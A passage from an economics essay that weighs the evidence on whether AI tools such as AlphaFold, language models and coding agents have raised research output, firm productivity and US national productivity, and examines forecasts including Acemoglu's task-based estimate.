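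The growth estimate depends heavily on which results are used and on the value of θ. Using only the ImageNet results gives growth of 1.6 to 1.8 percent, while using only the object-finding results gives 3.1 to 3.9 percent. If existing ideas gave no help in finding new ones, θ would be 0, and the same change in β would raise growth only from about 0.4 to 0.8 percent. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that new ideas were getting harder to find, which is a reason to take lower values of θ seriously.

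It is also doubtful that other research will resemble computer vision, which has plenty of labelled data and runs its experiments on computers. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that extra computing may achieve less where data are scarce, though they expect laboratories to collect more data when a problem is valuable enough. Their figures describe people who build deep learning systems, while most scientists will only use those systems. For example, a biologist who looks up a protein in a free database has a new method but needs hardly any new equipment.

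### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does and how a drug might attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment has usually taken months or years, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Google DeepMind trained a deep network, AlphaFold 2, on shapes that laboratories had already worked out, to predict others from their amino acid sequences. In July 2021 the company released free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

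Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a laboratory that had identified a key protein in zebrafish reproduction but lacked the expertise to work out its structure. Some of the increase may have come from scientists switching proteins, so total protein research probably rose by less.

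Laboratories continued to determine protein structures experimentally at almost the same rate after AlphaFold, and researchers seem to use its predictions to help with this work. Hill and Stein found no evidence that early-stage drug development was yet targeting the proteins newly covered by AlphaFold.

Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more favourable account, based on a study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) that linked 550,000 publications directly or indirectly to AlphaFold 2. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more novel experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite research linked to it as to cite typical structural biology research.

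These findings can be consistent with Hill and Stein's, because the laboratories that adopt a new tool are often the most active ones, and they can produce more even if the field as a whole does not. Hill and Stein's comparison is better evidence of AlphaFold's effect because it does not depend on which laboratories chose to use it.

AlphaFold seems to have broadened research. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. By contrast, NPR (2026) reported that AI was helping scientists advance their careers and pursue specific questions in more depth, but not necessarily helping science as a whole. AlphaFold may be unusual because it supplied information about proteins that few people had studied, while many AI tools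 work best where data are already plentiful.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has changed faster than biology. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). They took an average of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

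Mathematicians have traditionally needed little equipment, so their research depended almost entirely on skilled labour. In this case, people chose the problems and a computer found the proofs. Anyone with access to such a model can now get more results by paying for more computing. This is much closer to the scenario Besiroglu and colleagues describe than looking up a protein is.

Theoretical computer science has the same advantage as mathematics, because its results are proofs and nobody has to build anything to check them. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but most experimental sciences have no equivalent.

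A proof may have no economic use for a long time, though. RSA encryption, which dates from the 1970s, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Even an algorithm that is faster in theory can be useless in practice. The theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have long been slower than simpler ones at any size people need. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can do original research, but they give little indication of how soon that research will affect productivity.

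### More ideas than tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

The equation for ideas gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week can do the old work in 33 hours, so putting all the saved time into research is like having 40 ÷ 33 = 1.21 times as many researchers. With γ at 0.4, 21 percent more effort produces about 8 percent more ideas. If every researcher in the country gained this much, annual productivity growth might rise from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. That would be valuable over several decades but almost impossible to see in a few years of data.

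Even this may be too high. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) points out that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Also, 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's work.

The calculation also assumes that extra effort can go wherever it is needed. In the survey, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

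Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one usually proves correct. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses without improving them, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month and its backlog grows. If AI helps it choose better hypotheses, so that two in ten prove correct, discoveries double without extra tests. Discovery can therefore speed up while the backlog grows, but only if AI also improves the choice of what to test.

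Scientists still use language models largely for ordinary desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. This saves time within existing ways of doing research, whereas AlphaFold and the mathematics results come closer to a new method of invention.

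Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model. It estimated that current AI could roughly double scientific output in computational fields, and raise it by up to 16 times in its most optimistic scenario, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Laboratory work limited the estimated gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell AI to scientists, so their estimates of its benefits deserve more caution than their findings about its limits.

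Robots could reduce the delay in laboratories. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for many researchers.

### From discovery to product

There is no good evidence yet that discoveries made with AI have raised economic growth. Discoveries raise economic output only when someone uses them to sell a better product or make an existing one more cheaply. Codreanu and colleagues study how scientists work, and the AlphaFold studies mostly count papers, structures and citations. In September 2026 Hall reported that drug discovery and experimental biology had not accelerated nearly as much as mathematics.

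Drugs are the most discussed example. A new drug typically takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, and about nine in ten of those that enter clinical trials fail. A drug started when DeepMind released its protein structures in 2021 would normally not be on sale until the early 2030s, so the lack of such drugs in 2026 proves little. It is more worrying that Hill and Stein did not find an increase in early-stage drug development, since that should come first.

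Faster discovery alone also has a limited effect on the number of new drugs. Suppose discovery takes four years, and trials and approval take another eight. If AI halves the time discovery takes, each drug reaches patients after ten years instead of twelve. But if companies can afford to put only 100 drugs a year into trials and 10 succeed, they still produce 10 new drugs a year. Raising the success rate from 10 to 15 percent would produce five more each year from the same number of trials.

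AlphaFold may help with drug development, but probably not very much by itself. Many drugs fail because they do too little for patients or have harmful side effects, and both depend on far more than the shape of one protein. *AlphaFold in drug discovery* (Henderson, 2026) explains that whether a predicted structure is reliable enough for a decision about chemistry depends on the protein and the question. Researchers still have to make the molecule and test it.

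Manufacturing adds another delay. A chemist may need only a few grams of a new battery material to show that it works, but a manufacturer has to produce tonnes of it at a consistent quality and a reasonable price. Carmakers may then have to redesign their batteries and test them for safety. AI can help with the design, but it cannot make a battery age several years in a week, and companies still have to pay for the factory.

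Weather forecasting avoids most of these steps. Stanford HAI (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, an AI system that replaced the whole sequence of calculations in a conventional forecast. Forecasters can check each prediction against the actual weather within days, and they can supply forecasts to millions of people without a factory. But most people get forecasts free, so a better forecast raises measured output only indirectly, for example when a farmer harvests a crop before a storm.

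## Have language models raised output in firms and in national figures?

Language models have greatly raised the output of some workers, especially programmers, but much of the gain does not reach customers or show up in company accounts. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did between 2005 and 2022. AI probably explains only a small part of this faster growth so far, although economists disagree about how small.

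### A call-centre assistant

The best-known early measurement comes from *Generative AI at Work*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond first published in 2023. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave different groups of agents an assistant at different times. The assistant, built on an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers compared agents who had received the assistant with those who did not yet have it.

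Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved. The assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked well, so beginners seem to have picked up the best agents' habits from it.

This is better evidence than a test score because a resolved problem is close to a finished product. But faster agents don't cause customers to have more problems. If the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 12 percent fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.12). For example, if agents were a tenth of its staff, the company could produce as much as before with 1.2 percent fewer people.

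### Twice as many code changes

Programmers have been studied more than any other group of AI users, and the early results were mixed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave randomly selected developers a tool that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised completed tasks by 26 percent. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. In another randomised trial, experienced programmers working on open-source projects took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

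Newer tools can write and edit whole programs. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging adds it to the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

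AI use may not account for the whole increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output by 46 percent. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use.

The 46 percent estimate could be too low, because the comparison removes anything that helped everyone at once, such as automated code review, or too high, because developers with a lot to write may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give increases of 14 and 18 percent, but neither is statistically significant.

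Engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The company was getting more real code, though its records cannot show how much that code was worth.

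Reviewers had trouble keeping up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19 to 84 percent. Scientific American reports on studies in which developers released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release, so the stable quality at this company may not be typical.

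The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Spending on its main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. This spending was still small next to a programmer's pay. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. Many large firms depend on old code, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for the industry.

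### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the gains extended to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

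The first generation of tools suggested code as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third carried out whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations, where 1 means no change.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
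| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

A developer with all three tools saves 180 percent more sets of changes but issues only 30 percent more releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and judge whether the result is ready. These tasks limit the gain, as the other 18 minutes of the appointment did in the dermatology clinic.

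Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. An elasticity of zero would mean that it does not help at all. They estimate 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, that gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

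In a model where output depends on both code and human work, doubling the amount of code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, and that gain shrinks to 10 percent if the output must pass through another stage of the same kind. Better code-writing tools cannot overcome this limit, but tools that also review and test code in place of people can, and the newest agents have begun to take over that work.

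The gain shrinks further when software reaches the public. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more modestly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these stores, and a growing share of new apps have hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues also mention that language models tripled the number of new book titles on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

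People may need more time to find the good apps. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. If a bank improves the program that processes its loans, nothing new appears in an app store, but the bank may need fewer hours for each loan. National statistics could miss part of this gain, because statisticians value in-house software largely by what it cost to write. If programmers produce twice as much for the same pay, most of the benefit will show up only when the rest of the firm produces more.

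### Company profits

In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reports that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed see some effect of AI on operating profit. The share has not grown, although models have improved a great deal. In late 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI, so most companies that use it apparently see no effect on profit.

But profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. Suppose every accounting firm in a city uses AI to do the same work in 10 percent fewer hours, and competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Productivity has risen by 11 percent, but profits have not changed. A firm can also raise its profit by taking customers from a rival without becoming more productive. Even so, if large gains were common, more than 37 percent of companies would probably have noticed some effect.

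Managers' own estimates of productivity tend to be more optimistic. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, published a comparison of the productivity gains that firms attributed to AI with the gains implied by the changes in revenue and employment that they also attributed to it. An executive might say that AI had made staff 3 percent more productive, but that it had raised revenue by 1 percent and left employment unchanged, which implies a gain of only 1 percent. The researchers think the gap probably reflects delayed sales and better quality that has not yet raised revenue. Some executives may also overestimate the benefits.

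Goldman Sachs analysts reported productivity gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026). Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that gains in single tasks do not automatically raise a firm's productivity or wages, partly because the results depend heavily on the firm's other investments.

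### The missing white-collar jobs

Firms may also use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying them off, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

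An estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 40 million white-collar jobs in 2019. After seven years there would be 44.4 million if they had grown by 1.5 percent a year, and 42.9 million if they had grown by 1.0 percent. Changing the assumed trend by half a percentage point therefore changes the estimate by 1.5 million jobs.

The timing also makes it hard to explain the gap by AI alone. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few firms had reorganised any work around it. Technology companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had just risen steeply, which made it more expensive to expand. AI more plausibly explains why the gap persisted in 2025 and 2026 than why it began.

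Some of the evidence on young workers points to AI. Brynjolfsson and other Stanford researchers reported in 2025 that workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had done worse than others. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, and that human-resources executives see AI mostly leading firms to merge roles and avoid hiring. This fits the Burning Glass finding that the missing workers were never hired. But Brookings reviewed the research and called the evidence on jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Brynjolfsson himself said in August 2026 that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

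The missing jobs amount to a little under 1 percent of American employment. Even if AI caused the whole gap and firms produced just as much without those workers, output per worker would rise by only about 1 percent over several years.

### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI can also raise national output before anyone benefits from using it, because companies spend money building and equipping data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US central bank, describe a steep rise in this spending. They also report that the companies making AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's sales. Demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other equipment enough to affect overall inflation.

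A data centre adds less to American output than it costs. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported equipment. The whole $10 billion counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the imports, so output rises by $4 billion. If the company spends the same amount the next year, output stays $4 billion higher but does not grow further, because only an increase in spending adds to growth.

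Construction also takes labour, and if building the data centre takes as many hours as producing $4 billion of average output, labour productivity does not change. It may rise later, when the equipment is running and the country has more capital for each hour of work. Total factor productivity should rise only if people get more out of that equipment than would be expected from its cost.

AI companies' revenue can also rise without raising national output. If a law firm pays $1 million for chatbot subscriptions and sells no more legal work than before, the AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, but the law firm's output, measured as sales minus purchases from other businesses, falls by the same amount. National output rises only if the lawyers produce more, save on something else or free some of their time for other work.

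Official accounts suggest that AI equipment had added little to growth by 2024. *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes 0.3 percentage points of that year's 2.7 percent growth in capital to all information-processing equipment. Capital has a weight of a little under 0.4 in these accounts, so the equipment added about 0.1 percentage points to output growth. The category includes medical and office equipment as well as AI chips, so AI's share was smaller. Research and software contributed more, but they also include much that is unrelated to AI. Data-centre spending has since grown much larger.

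### American productivity since 2022

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This means it rose about 0.9 percent during the quarter, a pace that would add up to 3.6 percent if it continued for a year. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year ending in that quarter, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This implies that growth averaged an annual rate of about 1.6 percent in the previous three quarters.

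Single quarters are a poor guide because they vary so much. A year earlier, the annual rate had reached 4.9 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 4.9% mystery*). Economists at Morgan Stanley thought much of that rise was cyclical, meaning it came from the business cycle and not from a lasting improvement.

Longer periods do show a change. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent during the computer boom. The BLS figures below are for private business outside farming, in percent a year.

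| | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Labour productivity | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Both measures of productivity have grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but neither has matched 2000–07. Growth also slowed in 2025, while companies were adopting AI quickly. Of the 2.2 percent growth in labour productivity that year, extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 points, changes in the skills and experience of the workforce 0.4 points, and total factor productivity 0.8 points. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

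### Surplus workers or new technology?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that most of the improvement in output per worker came from firms letting go of workers they did not need. During 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more staff than they could use because they expected demand to recover quickly. A firm that cuts its staff from 100 to 90 and produces as much as before raises its output per worker by 11 percent without any new technology.

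Luck finds that productivity in the national figures has risen recently mainly because labour input has grown more slowly. Its growth was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. In the computer boom, by contrast, output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3 percent. Productivity also jumped after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when firms cut hours faster than output. Luck thinks the recent increase looks more like those recoveries than the computer boom.

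Hours fell slightly in 2024 but rose by 0.4 percent in 2025 on the official figures, so Luck overstates a little in describing them as falling. Slower growth in hours could also reflect a real improvement in technology. If AI let 90 people do the work of 100, the firm in the example would look exactly the same. Fewer immigrants and more retirements would slow the growth of hours too, and firms that kept expanding would have to get more from each hour.

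A second measure, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives a similar result from different data. The Overshoot explains that output can rise because people work harder or use their equipment more intensively, without becoming more efficient. For example, a café with two staff might serve 100 customers on a quiet day and 110 on a busy one. Its total factor productivity, as ordinarily measured, is 10 percent higher on the busy day, even though its methods haven't improved. The bank's measure tries to remove this effect. Nobody can observe effort directly, so the bank estimates it from other signs, such as changes in the hours each employee works.

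The adjusted measure mentioned earlier rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Nearly all of the growth must therefore have come from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, or more intensive use of capital and workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May 2026, reaches the same conclusion for the period since 2022, attributing the improvement so far to workers having better tools. AI may be one of those tools, so the measure is consistent with some effect from AI, but not with a large gain beyond the cost of the equipment and software.

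### Do industries that use more AI do better?

National totals cannot show whether AI or surplus staff explains the change, so Luck also compared industries. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have improved most. Luck tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' hours slowed most after 2022 or whose productivity had sped up by 2024.

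The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 predicted how much its hours slowed, even when Luck included a measure of AI exposure in the same calculation. The AI measures still predicted nothing. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it tests the two explanations against each other on the same data.

The main limitation of Luck's analysis is that the industry data stop in 2024. Suppose that workers in a heavily exposed industry used language models for 5 percent of their hours that year and were 14 percent more productive in those hours, like the call-centre agents. That would have raised the industry's productivity by 0.7 percent. Ordinary changes in demand or prices can easily move an industry's productivity by more than that, so Luck might have found nothing even if AI was working as well as its supporters believed. Luck acknowledges that the result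 rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024.

Official industry figures show no obvious link between AI use and productivity growth. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that retail and farming led the growth in total factor productivity in 2024. For 2019 to 2024, BLS's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026) ranks the management of companies first, followed by mining and by professional and technical services. Professional services use a lot of AI, but mining does not, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT.

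In 2025 labour productivity fell in 14 of 20 manufacturing industries, according to BLS (2026). The six industries where it rose had all cut hours. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. So the national improvement is not coming from most factories, but these figures are a weak test of language models, which office workers use far more than factory workers do.

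Data on service industries would be more informative. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* with results for 2025, so economists can now extend Luck's comparison by a year. If AI exposure still doesn't predict productivity growth in 2025 and 2026, after the spread of agents that can complete whole tasks, the age of the data will be a much less plausible explanation.

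Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, report results more favourable to AI. Their study comes from the agency that compiles the American national accounts. The accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they estimate its effect indirectly. Their main model associates AI with higher productivity and lower use of other inputs. They also test an alternative model and describe their estimates as early, so the study is more a reason to keep looking for an effect across industries than proof that one exists.

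### The case that AI is already helping

Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for an AI effect in February 2026, when revised figures cut the number of jobs the United States had added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson used this as part of the evidence for a "harvest phase" and for an estimate of 2.7 percent productivity growth, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson also described a small group of "power users" who had automated whole sequences of work with AI agents and finished in hours what used to take weeks.

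Later figures weakened the case, which relied partly on forecasts that output had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the first official estimate was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. It also notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual. In March the Bureau put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson has a financial interest in AI's success because he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

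Other economists also see signs of AI in the data. Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in particular tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that information and communication companies produced more with fewer staff in the third quarter of 2025, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. But that sector includes many of the firms that sell AI, so its output can rise when customers buy more AI services, even if those customers do not become more productive.

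The best argument on this side is that faster growth has lasted. Firms can cut surplus workers only once. If they had too many in 2021, most should have cut them well before 2026, yet productivity still rose by 2.1 percent in the latest year. The computer boom also began with conflicting signals, and its size became clear only later. According to Fortune (2026), the San Francisco researchers warn that people can usually recognise the start of a long productivity boom only in hindsight.

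But lasting growth does not show that AI is the cause, and the improvement began too early for AI to explain all of it. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and they call AI's effect on productivity small so far. Their view carries some weight because they expect large and lasting effects later.

A rough calculation from hours worked with AI gives a similar answer. According to Harvard's tracker, workers use generative AI for 5.3 percent of their working hours. If AI makes those hours 14 percent more productive, as in the call centre, it raises national output per hour by about 0.7 percent. If it makes them 30 percent more productive, as in Goldman's two best uses, the gain is 1.6 percent. Spread over the years since the start of 2023, these gains would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which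 has risen by about one point.

The true figure could be higher, because the calculation leaves out software that runs without anyone watching it and because most of the gain probably came in the last two years. It could also be lower if the gains shrink in other jobs as they do between writing code and releasing software, since a good part of the 0.7 to 1.6 percent would then not yet have become anything a customer would pay for.

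## What does the record so far imply for forecasts?

AI's small effect on the economy so far is poor evidence that its effect will stay small. One decade's productivity growth has been almost useless for predicting the next, and in some models AI does little for years and then transforms the economy. The record is a better guide to how long firms take to adopt a technology that already works. Forecasters with the same evidence make very different predictions, mostly because they disagree about how much work AI will be unable to do and whether it can take over AI research.

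### From one decade to the next

In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, cut its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year. Growth had been weak for a decade, and expecting it to stay weak seemed sensible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how well such reasoning has worked. They took American productivity figures from 1948 to 2016, averaged growth over ten-year periods, and used each average to predict the next ten years. For labour productivity, in percent a year, the best-fitting line was:

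next decade's growth = 1.95 + 0.086 × last decade's growth

The regression line predicts growth of about 2.0 percent after a decade of 1 percent growth, and 2.2 percent after a decade of 3 percent growth. The previous decade's growth accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation (an R-squared of 0.009). The R-squared was 0.023 for total factor productivity and 0.030 for total factor productivity adjusted for how intensively workers and machines are used.

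These results are less precise than they look. The regressions use 50 pairs of ten-year periods, but 69 years of data contain only about six pairs of decades that don't overlap. When the researchers allowed for this by grouping the data by decade, the 0.086 estimate had a standard error of 0.28, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, more than half of a slump would carry over into the next decade. The regressions therefore give no evidence that slumps last, but they can't rule it out.

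They also cannot support a forecast of explosive growth, because no decade in the data had any. They predict a return to about 2 percent, and American growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 2019.

How much a weak record should count against a forecast depends on what the forecast implied for these years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives equal odds to two views. The first is that AI will transform the economy by 2045, with a 90 percent chance of little visible effect by 2026. The second is that it never will, which makes little effect certain. Seeing little effect lowers the probability of the first view only from 50 to 47 percent. If the first view had implied just a 20 percent chance of such a slow start, its probability would fall to 17 percent. The record counts against Andrew Ng's 2017 claim about the next several years, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast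 for the 2040s.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low forecast does not extrapolate from past growth at all. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated it in 2024. As Acemoglu explains in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), if AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, its effect on the whole economy is a simple product:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

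Acemoglu based each part on earlier research. About 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, were exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. That makes 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks AI would save 27 percent of labour costs, and labour was 53.5 percent of total costs, so the overall saving would be 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 percent because he expected some of the remaining tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

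The 19.9 percent came from an assessment of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could help with, either directly or through software built on it. Models have since become much better at long tasks. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The exposed share must be higher now, though it still excludes most physical work.

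The 23 percent figure is the weakest input. It came from research on computer vision, where firms typically had to pay for a separate system for each job. Language models need much less adapting, and their cost has been falling steeply. Workers already spend 5.3 percent of their hours using generative AI, more than the 4.6 percent of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after a decade. The two figures are not quite comparable, since someone can use a chatbot for an hour without saving any money.

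Acemoglu's estimated saving of 27 percent has held up best. It is the average of two experiments, one of them the call-centre study from the previous section. If AI tools help a developer release 30 percent more software in the same time, each release takes 23 percent less time, which is close to his estimate. The saving is much larger when an agent does a whole task alone and a person only checks the result.

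Labour's share of costs is 53.5 percent in every column of the table, but the other inputs vary. The first column uses Acemoglu's numbers, and the other two use invented ones to show how much the result can change.

| | Acemoglu | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 30% | 60% |
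| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

None of the high inputs is absurd for the mid-2030s, and together they raise the estimate more than twentyfold. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation with different evidence and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is probably much too low for AI in general, and is best read as a forecast of what the chatbots of 2023 would do if they improved little.

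Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues may be the most important way AI affects the economy. Acemoglu can fairly reply that the estimate covers only ten years. A drug that AI helped to discover in 2026, for example, would probably not be on sale by 2034.

### Bottlenecks

Multiplying shares by savings works well for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on the work that AI cannot do.

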